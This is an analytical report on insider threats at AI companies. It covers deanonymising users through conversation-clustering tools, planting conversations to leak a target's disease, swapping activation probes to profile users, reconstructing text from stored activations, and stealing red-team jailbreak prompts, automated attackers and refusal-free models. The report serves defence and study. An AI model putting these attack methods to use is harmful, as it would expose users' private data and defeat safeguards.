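Fixed categories would reduce this power, because an analyst who can only count existing labels can't invent a category for government critics. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use sorts conversations with five classifiers, each with up to 333 predefined labels, and that OpenAI publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. But an analyst limited to fixed categories also can't discover kinds of misuse that nobody anticipated, and finding those was one of the main reasons for building Clio.

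Business customers are getting some of this power over their own staff. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) describes reports in which Claude analyses a sample of a team's transcripts and answers an administrator's custom questions about usage and cost. Owners can also let team leads run reports on their own groups. Anthropic states that the reports aren't for evaluating individual performance or making employment decisions. But unless the software requires a larger group, a finding about a team of four may effectively be about one person.

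### What a research run could still reveal

An insider who can access only research runs is in a much weaker position, but the protections have gaps that insiders could exploit more easily than outsiders could.

The choice of sample leaves one gap. Suppose an analyst filters conversations for the name of the nurse's hospital and finds a cluster of 60 accounts complaining about unsafe staffing. The cluster's description leaves out the hospital's name, so it would probably pass the final privacy check. The analyst still knows the name from the filter. This wouldn't expose the nurse, but the hospital's managers or its insurer might pay for the information. A reviewer would probably miss this from the output alone, but should catch it by checking the filter before the run.

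Subtraction can also recover a number that the system has hidden. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations sorted by the user's frustration. The results show 70 percent "low" and 29 percent "medium", and the system suppresses the "high" group because it is too small. Since the categories cover every conversation, exactly one must be "high". Anthropic considers this a privacy harm only if it leads to information about an identifiable person or group. That seems right for a random sample of strangers, but if the 100 conversations came from one small company, it might be fairly easy to guess who the frustrated person was.

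Repeated runs make subtraction more powerful. An analyst could count how many people in a group of 200 are looking for a new job, remove one person, and count again. If the total falls from 81 to 80, that person is probably job hunting, even though both totals are far above any sensible threshold. The models' answers vary a little between runs, so a difference of one could be noise, but repeating the comparison would help show whether it is.

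Anthropic argues that combining studies is not an effective way to identify people, because each study draws its own random sample from its own period. It would revisit this if it ran several studies on the same sample. Insiders may have more freedom than outside researchers to refine their searches. Anthropic explains that its own teams refine their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this, because a new privacy review before sharing each dataset would have made their studies infeasible. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that some internal refinements don't get a new review.

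### The Imperial College audit

Before releasing data from the three outside studies, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to break its privacy protections. Anthropic gave the lab two weeks and provided the clusters it planned to publish, a written threat model (whom the protections must withstand and what counts as a failure), and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more.

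The team could not reidentify any user or find any violation of the threat model, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence because the cluster's description had kept phrases distinctive of that software. Anthropic did not count this as a violation, since many unrelated people used the project and the team couldn't connect any of them to the cluster. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording.

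Two weeks of failed attempts by specialists is decent evidence that the published data is safe from a competent outsider, but it is hardly evidence about insiders. The threat model covers only an adversary who works from what Anthropic publishes, and it explicitly excludes Anthropic's internal use of Insights. An internal analyst may be able to choose the sample, rerun the questions and see clusters before staff redact them. Some of those clusters would interest an insider who wanted working attacks. In the three studies, staff redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the open-ended clusters they reviewed because the descriptions revealed how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

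### Planting conversations

Annamalai and colleagues tested an adversary who can plant conversations in the data as well as read the results. They attacked a local copy of Clio, not the live system. They mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 chats from WildChat, a public dataset, and assumed that the attacker already knew a target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker's conversations were designed to join the target's cluster and make the models include the target's disease in the cluster's description.

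The attack could extract the disease in up to 65 percent of cases, with almost no wrong answers, when a copy of the system ran on Qwen models rather than Anthropic's own. With Claude models, the best version of the attack named the right disease for 39 percent of targets, compared with 22 percent for a model that guessed from just the age, gender and symptom. In a larger test with 100,000 chats, the attack on the Claude version confidently extracted the disease for only 2 percent of targets, all of them correctly, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

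Most worryingly, when Annamalai and colleagues ran the final privacy check on 163 clusters from which their attack had extracted a disease, it flagged none of them. The model tended to treat age, gender and illness as too general to identify anyone, which is true of each detail alone but not of the combination.

Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but impractical. It publishes a study's sampling period only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling, form a large enough cluster, and get past automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious actors already send Claude conversations in bulk.

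Random sampling makes this attack harder. Suppose, for illustration, that a study samples 250,000 conversations out of 100 million, or one in 400. An attacker who needs 49 planted chats in the sample, the number used in the main experiments, would have to plant about 20,000. The target's chat would still have only a one in 400 chance of being sampled. Anthropic is therefore probably right that this is a poor way for an outsider to spy on a particular person. It would work better for an attacker who has a long list of targets and doesn't mind which of them is exposed.

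An insider who can choose the sample avoids most of these obstacles. They could pick a small set of conversations that is certain to include the target's. Planting 49 chats would then be enough, and that would take an afternoon. An insider with access to safety runs would not need to plant any.

Differential privacy offers firmer protection by adding random noise so that no single record can change the output by more than a set amount. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a system of this kind at its stronger setting, and 15 to 51 percent of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the model, compared with 100 percent against Clio. But the noise makes the summaries less useful, and Tamkin and colleagues found such guarantees hard to apply to free text. Differential privacy also would not help with safety runs, because their purpose is to find particular accounts.

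### Uber's God View

Staff can misuse a tool for monitoring a whole service to track one customer, as happened at Uber. The company's staff had a live map, known internally as God View, of its cars and the customers who had ordered them. Managers could use it to see where there were too few drivers. In November 2014, BuzzFeed News reported that the head of Uber's New York office had used Uber's systems to track one of its reporters without her permission. When she arrived for an interview, he was waiting outside with his phone and told her that he had been tracking her. Former employees told BuzzFeed that God View was widely available to corporate staff.

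Uber responded by assuring the public that it closely monitored access to customers' data and allowed it only for legitimate business purposes. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive claims by companies, examined those assurances in a 2017 complaint. It found that Uber had built an automated system to monitor employees' access in December 2014 and had stopped using it by about August 2015. The FTC said that Uber had neither designed nor staffed the system to keep up with thousands of employees and contractors.

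For several months after that, according to the complaint, Uber monitored access only to the accounts of certain high-profile users, such as its own executives. It did not check for other snooping unless an employee reported a colleague. Uber settled the case.

The most important difference between God View and a research run is that God View showed individuals to many staff. A safety run is more like God View, although Anthropic restricts the results to a few people. The FTC's findings are the more useful warning for AI companies. Uber's customers had no access records to check, so they couldn't have known that Uber had stopped monitoring staff access while still promising to do so. Users of AI chatbots are mostly in the same position.

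### Trading on usage data

An insider can also profit from usage data without learning anything about an individual. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that publishing Claude's most common uses could harm Anthropic commercially, since competitors would like to know them. Unpublished figures could be worth more, for example if they showed that customers were abandoning a product or that a new one had quickly become popular.

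Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, let employees easily profit from what they know. In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee after investigating their activity on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, told staff that the employee had used confidential company information in connection with the markets, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not reveal the employee's name or the details of the trades. WIRED's report, also covered in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, mentioned 77 suspicious positions in 60 cryptocurrency wallets, though a suspicious position doesn't show who placed the bet or what they knew.

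Nothing in these accounts suggests that the employee used conversation logs, usage telemetry or any other monitoring data. The confidential information could have been a launch date. The case shows that an employee of an AI company was willing to trade on inside knowledge, and that the company caught at least one person doing so.

In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, who had worked at Google as a software engineer since 2014, with using confidential search data to bet on Polymarket. According to Fortune (2026), he allegedly made more than $1.2 million by using the data behind Google's 2025 "Year in Search" lists before Google published them. One bet was that the singer d4vd would be the year's most-searched person, an outcome most traders considered almost impossible, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). Prosecutors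 also allege that he tried to hide the source and ownership of the money, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). Google said it was working with law enforcement.

A list of the year's most popular searches would pass any privacy check, because each entry combines searches by millions of people. Aggregation thresholds, however high, therefore offer no protection against this kind of abuse. The data was valuable because it was accurate and not yet public. If an AI company treated its usage statistics as safe to share widely among staff because they identify nobody, it would protect its users reasonably well but leave itself open to the same kind of trade.

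## What a model's activations reveal about its users

Activation probes read a model's internal numbers, whereas conversation logs and usage telemetry start from the text people type. Companies install probes for safety, but an insider who controlled one could in principle repurpose it to measure users' traits, such as their politics, health or mood.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, which researchers often call h. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, h contains 5,120 numbers.

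The simplest kind of probe has one weight for each number in h. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, b. If w is the list of weights, the total is w·h + b. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w·h + b)

Suppose a model had only three numbers per layer. One user asks how to get into someone else's email account, and the model computes h = (2, 1, 0). A probe for harmful requests has w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1, so the total is 4 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 2 and the score is 0.88. Another user asks for help with a letter protesting a new law, which gives h = (0, 2, 1). The total is −3 and the score is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.8, the system flags only the question about the email account.

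Now suppose an insider installs different weights, w = (−1, 3, 1) and b = −2, which they have trained to recognise critics of the government.

| Message | Harm probe | Politics probe |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into an email account | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Protesting against a law | 0.05 | 0.99 |

The system now flags the protester. The model, the messages and the activations are all the same as before.

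The weights come from labelled examples, such as requests someone has marked 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. Training software scores an example, subtracts the score from the label, multiplies h by the difference, and adds a fraction of the result to w. The email question has the label 1 and a score of 0.88, so this step would add a fraction of 0.12 × (2, 1, 0) to w. The software adjusts b in a similar way and repeats these steps until the scores mostly match the labels.

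A real conversation has thousands of tokens, so the probe must also combine their scores into one. A plain average can miss a short harmful passage. If ten consecutive tokens each score 5 and the other 9,990 each score −3, the average is about −2.99, which looks harmless. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind probe that takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which in this example would be 5.

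### Changing what a probe measures

A simple probe on one layer of Llama-2-Chat-13B needs about 10,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the model itself performs roughly 26 billion. Google DeepMind's best probes performed about as well as a language model that reads the prompt, and they used less than one ten-thousandth of the compute.

Most of the work is in building the access point, because engineers have to change the software that runs the model so that it passes h to the probe for every user without slowing the service down. Even training the probe can strain the infrastructure. Kramár and colleagues mostly avoided training on long prompts because it would have raised the cost more than tenfold.

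Once the access point exists, changing what it measures could be as simple as replacing one file. A probe's weights for a 5,120-number layer take up about 20 kilobytes, and a person who opened the file could not tell from the numbers whether the probe detected bomb-making or depression. This is an inference from how probes work, and AI companies may well restrict who can change these files or require someone to approve each change.

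An insider who replaced the harm probe would also risk getting caught, because the system would stop flagging the dangerous requests that engineers use to test it. Adding a second probe alongside the first would be safer for the insider.

### Can probes read personal traits?

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to read its users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They wanted to help users by showing them what a chatbot had inferred about them.

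The researchers had no suitable conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and the Llama model write 13,900 conversations in which the user was, for example, a teenager or a rich person. They trained the probes on 80 percent of these and tested them on the rest. One set of probes read the activations after the researchers had added a prompt such as "I think the age of this user is", and was right 94 to 98 percent of the time. Another set read the activations at the end of the user's message, with nothing added, and was right 91 to 96 percent of the time.

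The result without the added prompt is more relevant to insider abuse. It shows that an insider could use different weights to read four attributes from the same point in a conversation, and so would not need to change the model's input.

The probes were less accurate with real people. When 19 volunteers talked to the system, its predictions of their age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time after six turns. Labeling every volunteer a college-educated adult woman would have been right 82 to 86 percent of the time, because all 19 had degrees, 11 were women, and at least 17 were in the probe's "adult" category, which covers ages 18 to 64. Over all turns, the system was also less accurate for women (59 percent) than for men (70 percent). Chen and colleagues did not check its predictions of the volunteers' socioeconomic status.

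The probes may have scored highly on the artificial conversations because the wording alone revealed the users' attributes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) predicted the same four attributes from the frequency of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, without using a language model. Its predictions were right 91 to 98 percent of the time, beating every probe that didn't use the added prompt. The published accuracies therefore can't establish whether Llama forms a picture of its user. This might not matter to an insider, since a correct guess exposes the user either way, but the result suggests that the activations contained little about these attributes that the insider couldn't have got from the text.

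There is better evidence that models use such information. Llama had suggested direct flights to Hawaii, but claimed there weren't any after Chen and colleagues shifted its activations towards low socioeconomic status. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared conversations with and without demographic cues in five models, and found an internal signal that tracked changes in their recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. A high correlation links the signal to the model's behaviour, but the model can still be wrong about the user.

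Stereotypes probably cause some of these mistakes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examined how a model infers a user's gender from a message about lifting heavy weights at the gym. A probe that detected this inference could easily mislabel a woman who lifts weights as a man.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on Gemma and Llama models using two datasets of conversations with real people, which is a more realistic test than using role-played ones. The probes beat both random guessing and always choosing the most common group, but only in some of the later layers.

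These experiments make it plausible that an insider could repurpose a probe to sort users by age or gender, though with many mistakes. Extending the claim to politics, health or mood requires some guesswork. Health may be fairly easy to infer because many users describe their symptoms, and mood often shows in their wording. Political views are probably harder to infer from conversations about unrelated topics, such as spreadsheets.

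### Reading activations without labels

An insider would normally need labelled examples to train a new probe. Chen and colleagues had models generate them, which would be just as easy for an insider. But a probe trained on invented users may work badly on real ones. Google DeepMind had a similar problem with its harm probes, which did much worse when prompts were longer than those in the training data.

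Newer methods need no labels. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the model as its own teacher to recover what the model has inferred about a user from ordinary conversations. The technique can also change those inferences inside the model. In experiments, changing the inferred intent of the user changed how readily the model answered the same request.

Besides profiling people, an insider with this kind of write access might get the model to help a friend's account with requests it would normally refuse, or to refuse a critic's ordinary requests. Monitoring only requires reading activations, so a company can prevent this by giving the probe no way to alter them.

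The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built at Anthropic also works without labels. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain the information needed to rebuild it. An insider could read these descriptions without deciding in advance which trait to look for.

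But the descriptions can be badly misleading. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, even at points in the message before any plausible clue had appeared. The researchers traced the problem to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with answers in the original language. An insider relying on these descriptions to find Russian speakers would have picked out the wrong person.

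Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the tool's descriptions contain many false claims about the text, especially about names and other details. Broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens. They add that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all the tasks they used to test the descriptions.

### Turning activations back into text

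If a company deletes a conversation but keeps its activations, someone may still be able to recover every word.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same final vector in a standard language model, provided its parameters start at random values and it is trained in the usual way.

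In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's parameters. This function is so smooth that it must be zero either everywhere or only on a set of parameter values with no volume, like a curve on a page. They found parameters for which it isn't zero, which rules out the first possibility. Random starting parameters have no chance of falling in this zero-volume set, and the proof shows that training doesn't move them into it. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared vectors from 100,000 real prompts, in about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same.

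SIPIT, the method for recovering the text, needs the model and one layer's vector at every position. Starting at the first position, it tries different tokens until one produces a matching vector. It keeps that token and moves to the next position, where the vector depends only on the tokens already recovered and the one it is looking for. It uses the model's gradients to choose promising candidates, so it tries only a small part of the vocabulary.

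The method recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. Each prompt was 20 tokens long and took 28 seconds on average. The method also recovered 10-token prompts perfectly from two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even though the researchers had compressed their weights. The Llama prompts took about nine minutes each. At that rate, a 1,000-token conversation would take around 15 hours on one processor. This would be a slow way to read everyone's chats, but an insider could use it to read one person's.

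*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) objects that language models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense. Several of their components can give the same output for different inputs, so an input that produces nearly the right output may look nothing like the original. But it accepts that models are invertible if the inputs are limited to real text. Chatbot users type real text, so the lack of strict invertibility does little to protect them.

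The practical limits matter more. Nikolaou and colleagues left for future work the problem of recovering text from the final vector only, and their guarantee holds only if any noise in the vectors is small enough. A company could add more noise than that before storing the vectors, but a partial reconstruction might still reveal a lot.

The risk therefore depends on what the company keeps. The table is partly an inference from these results.

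| What the company keeps | What an insider could learn |
|---|---|
| Vectors at every position | The exact text, if the insider also has the model |
| One vector per conversation | Personal traits, and perhaps whether a guessed text is the right one |
| A harm score only | How harmful the probe judged the conversation to be |
| The text only | Everything above, by running the model on the text again |

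Nikolaou and colleagues call stored hidden states (activation vectors) "the prompt in disguise" and argue that they should have the same legal protection as the prompt. They contrast their position with a 2024 opinion from Hamburg's data protection commissioner, which argued that a model's parameters are not personal data. That opinion concerned what a model retains from its training data and did not address the activations a model computes for a user.

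Removing names and account numbers from a set of vectors would therefore not make the set anonymous. If a user typed their own name, someone could recover it from the vectors.

Storage costs give companies a reason not to keep every activation. At two bytes per number, one layer of Llama-2-Chat-13B produces about 10 kilobytes of activations for each token, roughly 2,500 times as much data as the text itself. A company would more likely keep activations only for a research sample or for flagged conversations.

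### Probes in use at AI companies

Google DeepMind has described its probes in the most technical detail. Kramár and colleagues focused on requests for help with hacking, which are hard to tell apart from legitimate security work. Their findings informed the probes Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

In the best design, the probe clears messages with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. The language model checked about 8 percent of messages, and the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone. The probes still have trouble with some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and the new designs did little to stop attackers who adapt to them.

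Kramár and colleagues disclose that their harmless examples included user traffic from which Google had removed personal information. This is a sensible precaution for the text, but it leaves the style and subject matter, from which staff with access could use a probe to infer a user's age or education.

OpenAI uses activation classifiers as the first stage of monitoring for its internal agents. In its August 2026 description, OpenAI says its safety, security and research teams respond to the most serious alerts, but it does not say how long it keeps activations or scores. It also describes reducing standing privileges in its research environment and improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs. Both measures should make insider abuse harder, though OpenAI presents them as protection against its models.

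Kramár and colleagues cite Anthropic's research on probes for detecting misuse and jailbreaks as evidence that the technique is promising and cheap. Anthropic can keep its scores for flagged chats for up to seven years. That limit could reasonably cover a probe's output too, though the policy's wording is unclear on this.

Anthropic has also disclosed that its interpretability researchers work with activations from real users' conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their tool on random chats from users who had agreed to let the company train on their conversations, and on traffic that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempted jailbreaks. They were testing whether Claude could distinguish tests from real use, and nothing suggests that they examined the users themselves. But someone with the same access could use the same tool to examine users.

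### Why an insider might not bother

There is no documented case of anyone at an AI company using a probe or stored activations to profile users. One likely reason is that there are usually easier ways to profile them.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes an easy attack that requires no training and no access to activations. An attacker puts someone's text into a prompt and asks an ordinary language model for the writer's age, location or gender. An insider with the conversation log could do the same in minutes and then check the answer by reading the chat.

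Probes can also protect privacy. If a company scores a message for harm and then deletes the text, a snooping employee sees only a score such as 0.05, which doesn't reveal that the user wrote about a divorce. Giving up this benefit because of a misuse that nobody has yet documented would be a mistake.

Still, a probe would suit some kinds of abuse, such as profiling every user, better than reading the logs would. At the 2024 price of a Clio run, analysing 10 million conversations a day with language models would cost about $4,900 a day, which someone in the finance department might notice. An extra probe would cost almost nothing and could rank users by their score for, say, hostility to a government.

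A probe runs while the model is answering, so it could also score conversations that the company doesn't store, such as those of a business customer whose text it has promised not to keep. An insider who saved the scores would have a record of the people in those conversations without ever opening a log.

The company might itself want to infer personal traits. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) observes that guessing users' demographics becomes part of chatbot companies' business as they introduce targeted advertising. Three of Chen and colleagues' 19 volunteers were already worried about this in 2024. At a company that sells such advertising, a probe for income might have an approved purpose, so an insider could misuse its scores without installing a probe.

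## Taking red-team tools and unpublished findings

An insider can learn about the company's users from conversation logs, usage telemetry and activations. An insider who takes red-team tooling can harm people who have never used the chatbot, because the tooling shows how to get past the safeguards on the company's models.

### What a red team holds

Red-teamers save the prompts that get a model to do things it should refuse, partly so they can rerun them on each new version to check that old weaknesses haven't come back. Nobody can write enough prompts by hand to cover everything, so teams also build automated attackers, which are models that write a prompt and use the target's answer to improve the next attempt.

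Some tests need a model that doesn't refuse. A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a weapon learns little if the model declines to answer, because an attacker may later find a way around the refusal. Its testers can learn more from a version trained without refusals. They may also need accounts exempt from some safeguards, since the company's systems might otherwise suspend a tester for repeatedly asking for malware.

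Red-teamers also write reports. A good report explains a weakness clearly enough for an engineer to reproduce it, so the report is just as useful to an attacker until the engineer fixes the weakness.

AI companies understandably publish little about what their red teams have stored. The table is an inference from what this kind of testing requires.

| Asset | Why someone would take it | What would make the stolen copy useless |
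|---|---|---|
| Working attack prompts | To get help the model normally refuses | Retraining the model or updating its classifiers, if the company knows what leaked |
| Automated attacker | To find new attacks after each fix | Very little |
| Model trained without refusals | To get dangerous help with no interruptions | Nothing, if the insider copied the whole model; ending access, if it runs only on company servers |
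| Reports of unfixed weaknesses | To sell them, or to claim a reward for them | Fixing the weaknesses |
| Exempt account | To use the live product without being blocked | Closing the account |

An automated attacker is probably worth more to a thief than any list of prompts. Suppose it succeeds once in every 2,000 attempts and each attempt costs a cent. A new working prompt would then cost $20 on average. If the company blocked that prompt, the thief could look for another, though a good fix would also make the next one more expensive to find.

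Most stolen red-team prompts should lose their value faster than stolen tools for hacking phones. An AI company runs its model on its own servers and can change it for every user at once, whereas a phone stays vulnerable until its owner installs an update. But the company must first know what leaked, and a prompt it has blocked may still work on a rival's model.

### Restricted models and findings

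The most capable models have made this material more dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations. A small group gained access to it on the day of the announcement by guessing its web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

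The group succeeded partly because one member was a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Bloomberg. The guess also relied on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group was still using the model when Bloomberg reported the breach later that month, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

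This is the documented case at an AI company that most resembles the thefts described here. A contractor's access apparently helped unauthorized people use a model. The case doesn't show that anyone took attack prompts or reports from Anthropic's red team.

Anthropic now sells restricted access more widely. In November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to its announcement. Fable has strong safeguards on hacking and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An approved Mythos account therefore has some of the value of a red-teamer's exempt account, and the insiders who could misuse it work for the customer. OpenAI similarly planned in September to limit the strongest hacking capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios'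 *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Findings can be as sensitive as models. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. Its researchers had discovered both attacks with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them fairly safely.

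By December the companies had become more careful. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their recent cryptography findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. Findings are harder to restrict than models because people can memorise them and take them elsewhere, as they can with a short attack prompt.

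### Exploits sold from Trenchant

The best documented insider theft of attack tools was at Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant makes exploits, code that uses software flaws to break into devices, and sells them to the US government and close allies. Like a red team's attacks, these exploits are valuable because nobody has fixed the flaws yet.

Peter Williams, an executive at Trenchant, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced to 87 months in February 2026. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in her publication Zero Day that the court later ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent company.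 Prosecutors had asked for $35 million.

Zetter's Zero Day article, *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, describes the scheme using court documents. Williams first contacted the broker, Operation Zero, under a false name in April 2022 and agreed to a price of about $240,000 for one exploit. A later contract was worth $2 million. The contracts typically promised a first payment once the buyer had confirmed that the code worked and more if it kept working. Williams had collected about $1.3 million by the time the FBI stopped him.

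Williams's job gave him "super user" access to Trenchant's secure network, so he could view all its activity, logs and data. The network was not connected to the internet. He copied the code onto a portable drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, moved it to a personal computer, and removed anything that identified him or his employer.

Trenchant learned of the theft in October 2024, when the FBI told the company that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Williams had just become general manager, and Trenchant had him oversee the person conducting its internal inquiry. The company then fired one of his subordinates, who told TechCrunch that he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to the Chrome exploits he was suspected of stealing. Prosecutors said that Williams stood by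 while the man took the blame.

Williams kept selling after the FBI had begun its own investigation. In June 2025 he agreed to sell another exploit for $500,000, and he sent the code a few days before agents interviewed him. At a second interview in August, they showed him receipts for the cryptocurrency payments, copies of his contracts and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, and he confessed. This evidence all concerned the sales, and nothing in these accounts of the case suggests that Trenchant's network monitoring had caught him copying the code.

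The most obvious missing control was a check on copying, such as two-person approval. One person could put the company's most valuable code on a portable drive without anyone else's agreement. The inquiry also needed someone in charge who had no stake in its result.

Better vetting would probably not have helped. Williams had worked for Australia's equivalent of the NSA, and he had been at Trenchant or one of the firms that became part of it for about six years before his first sale. He earned more than $2.25 million there during the years he was stealing. His lawyer blamed stress and exhaustion, and prosecutors blamed greed, but either would have been very hard to predict from a background check in 2016.

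### Bug reports resold at HackerOne

HackerOne runs bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. In 2022 one of its employees copied flaws from customers' confidential reports and sent them anonymously to the same customers, hoping for a second reward. According to The Hacker News (2022), the employee sorted incoming reports for various customers and had access to them from 4 April to 23 June.

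A customer exposed the scheme after receiving a report outside HackerOne's platform that used intimidating language and closely resembled one it already had, according to HackerOne's account, quoted in Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor*. Two people often find the same flaw independently, but the customer doubted that this had happened here.

HackerOne identified a suspect within 11 hours of hearing the customer's concerns in detail, according to The Stack (2022). It cut off the employee's access within a day, warned seven customers, and dismissed the employee a week later. HackerOne credited its earlier spending on access logs for the speed of the investigation, and Security Affairs reported that payment records also helped. A Twitter account with the same handle as the anonymous sender accused HackerOne of making baseless claims.

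Tighter permissions would have done little in this case. HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice said the access was central to the employee's daily work. The company had no system to detect suspicious reading before a customer complained. It later promised to develop software to spot unusual access and to hire more people to work on insider threats.

An AI company that pays outsiders to report ways around its safeguards has a similar problem, because somebody has to read the working attacks before engineers can fix the weaknesses. The HackerOne employee was also fairly easy to catch because the employee tried to sell the reports to companies that already had them, whereas a criminal buyer would have had no reason to complain.

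### Incident responders who joined the attackers

In December 2025 two cybersecurity professionals, Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, pleaded guilty to taking part in ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays. Goldberg had managed incident response at Sygnia, and Martin had negotiated with ransomware gangs for DigitalMint, according to Security Affairs' *Two US cybersecurity experts sentenced in ransomware case, third awaits July ruling*. A third man, Angelo Martino, who worked with Martin, pleaded guilty in April 2026.

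The attackers got their ransomware from a criminal group called BlackCat in return for 20 percent of any ransom, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. They attacked five American companies in 2023 and demanded between $300,000 and about $10 million from each of the four whose ransom demands are public. Only a medical device company paid, sending about $1.27 million, which left each man roughly $340,000 after BlackCat's share. The attackers also caused a leak of patients' data from a doctor's office.

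Goldberg and Martin were each sentenced to four years in prison. Martino got 70 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. He had also betrayed five ransomware victims he negotiated for, selling their insurance limits and internal negotiating positions to the gang so that it could demand as much as possible, according to the department's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*.

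Prosecutors have not said in their announcements what first exposed the men. It is hard to name a control at either employer that would have prevented the attacks, which relied on the men's own skills and on software they got from criminals. Martino's leaks did depend on his job. His firm could have kept a client's insurance limit from the negotiator, although this might have made honest negotiators less effective. DigitalMint denied any misconduct and cooperated with the investigation.

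A red-teamer at an AI company could do something similar to what Martino did without taking any tools. Someone who knows which weaknesses are still open, and roughly when engineers expect to fix them, could sell that information to an attacker who already has tools.

### How this differs from looking at records

A stolen attack tool can be used on new victims for as long as it works, and each buyer can resell it, even after the company catches the thief. By contrast, when a company catches a reviewer reading an ex-partner's chats, it can stop the reading by closing the reviewer's account. Anything the reviewer copied can still do harm, but mostly to the ex-partner.

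After Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, he sold at least one more tool. Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to a US Treasury statement quoted by MeriTalk.

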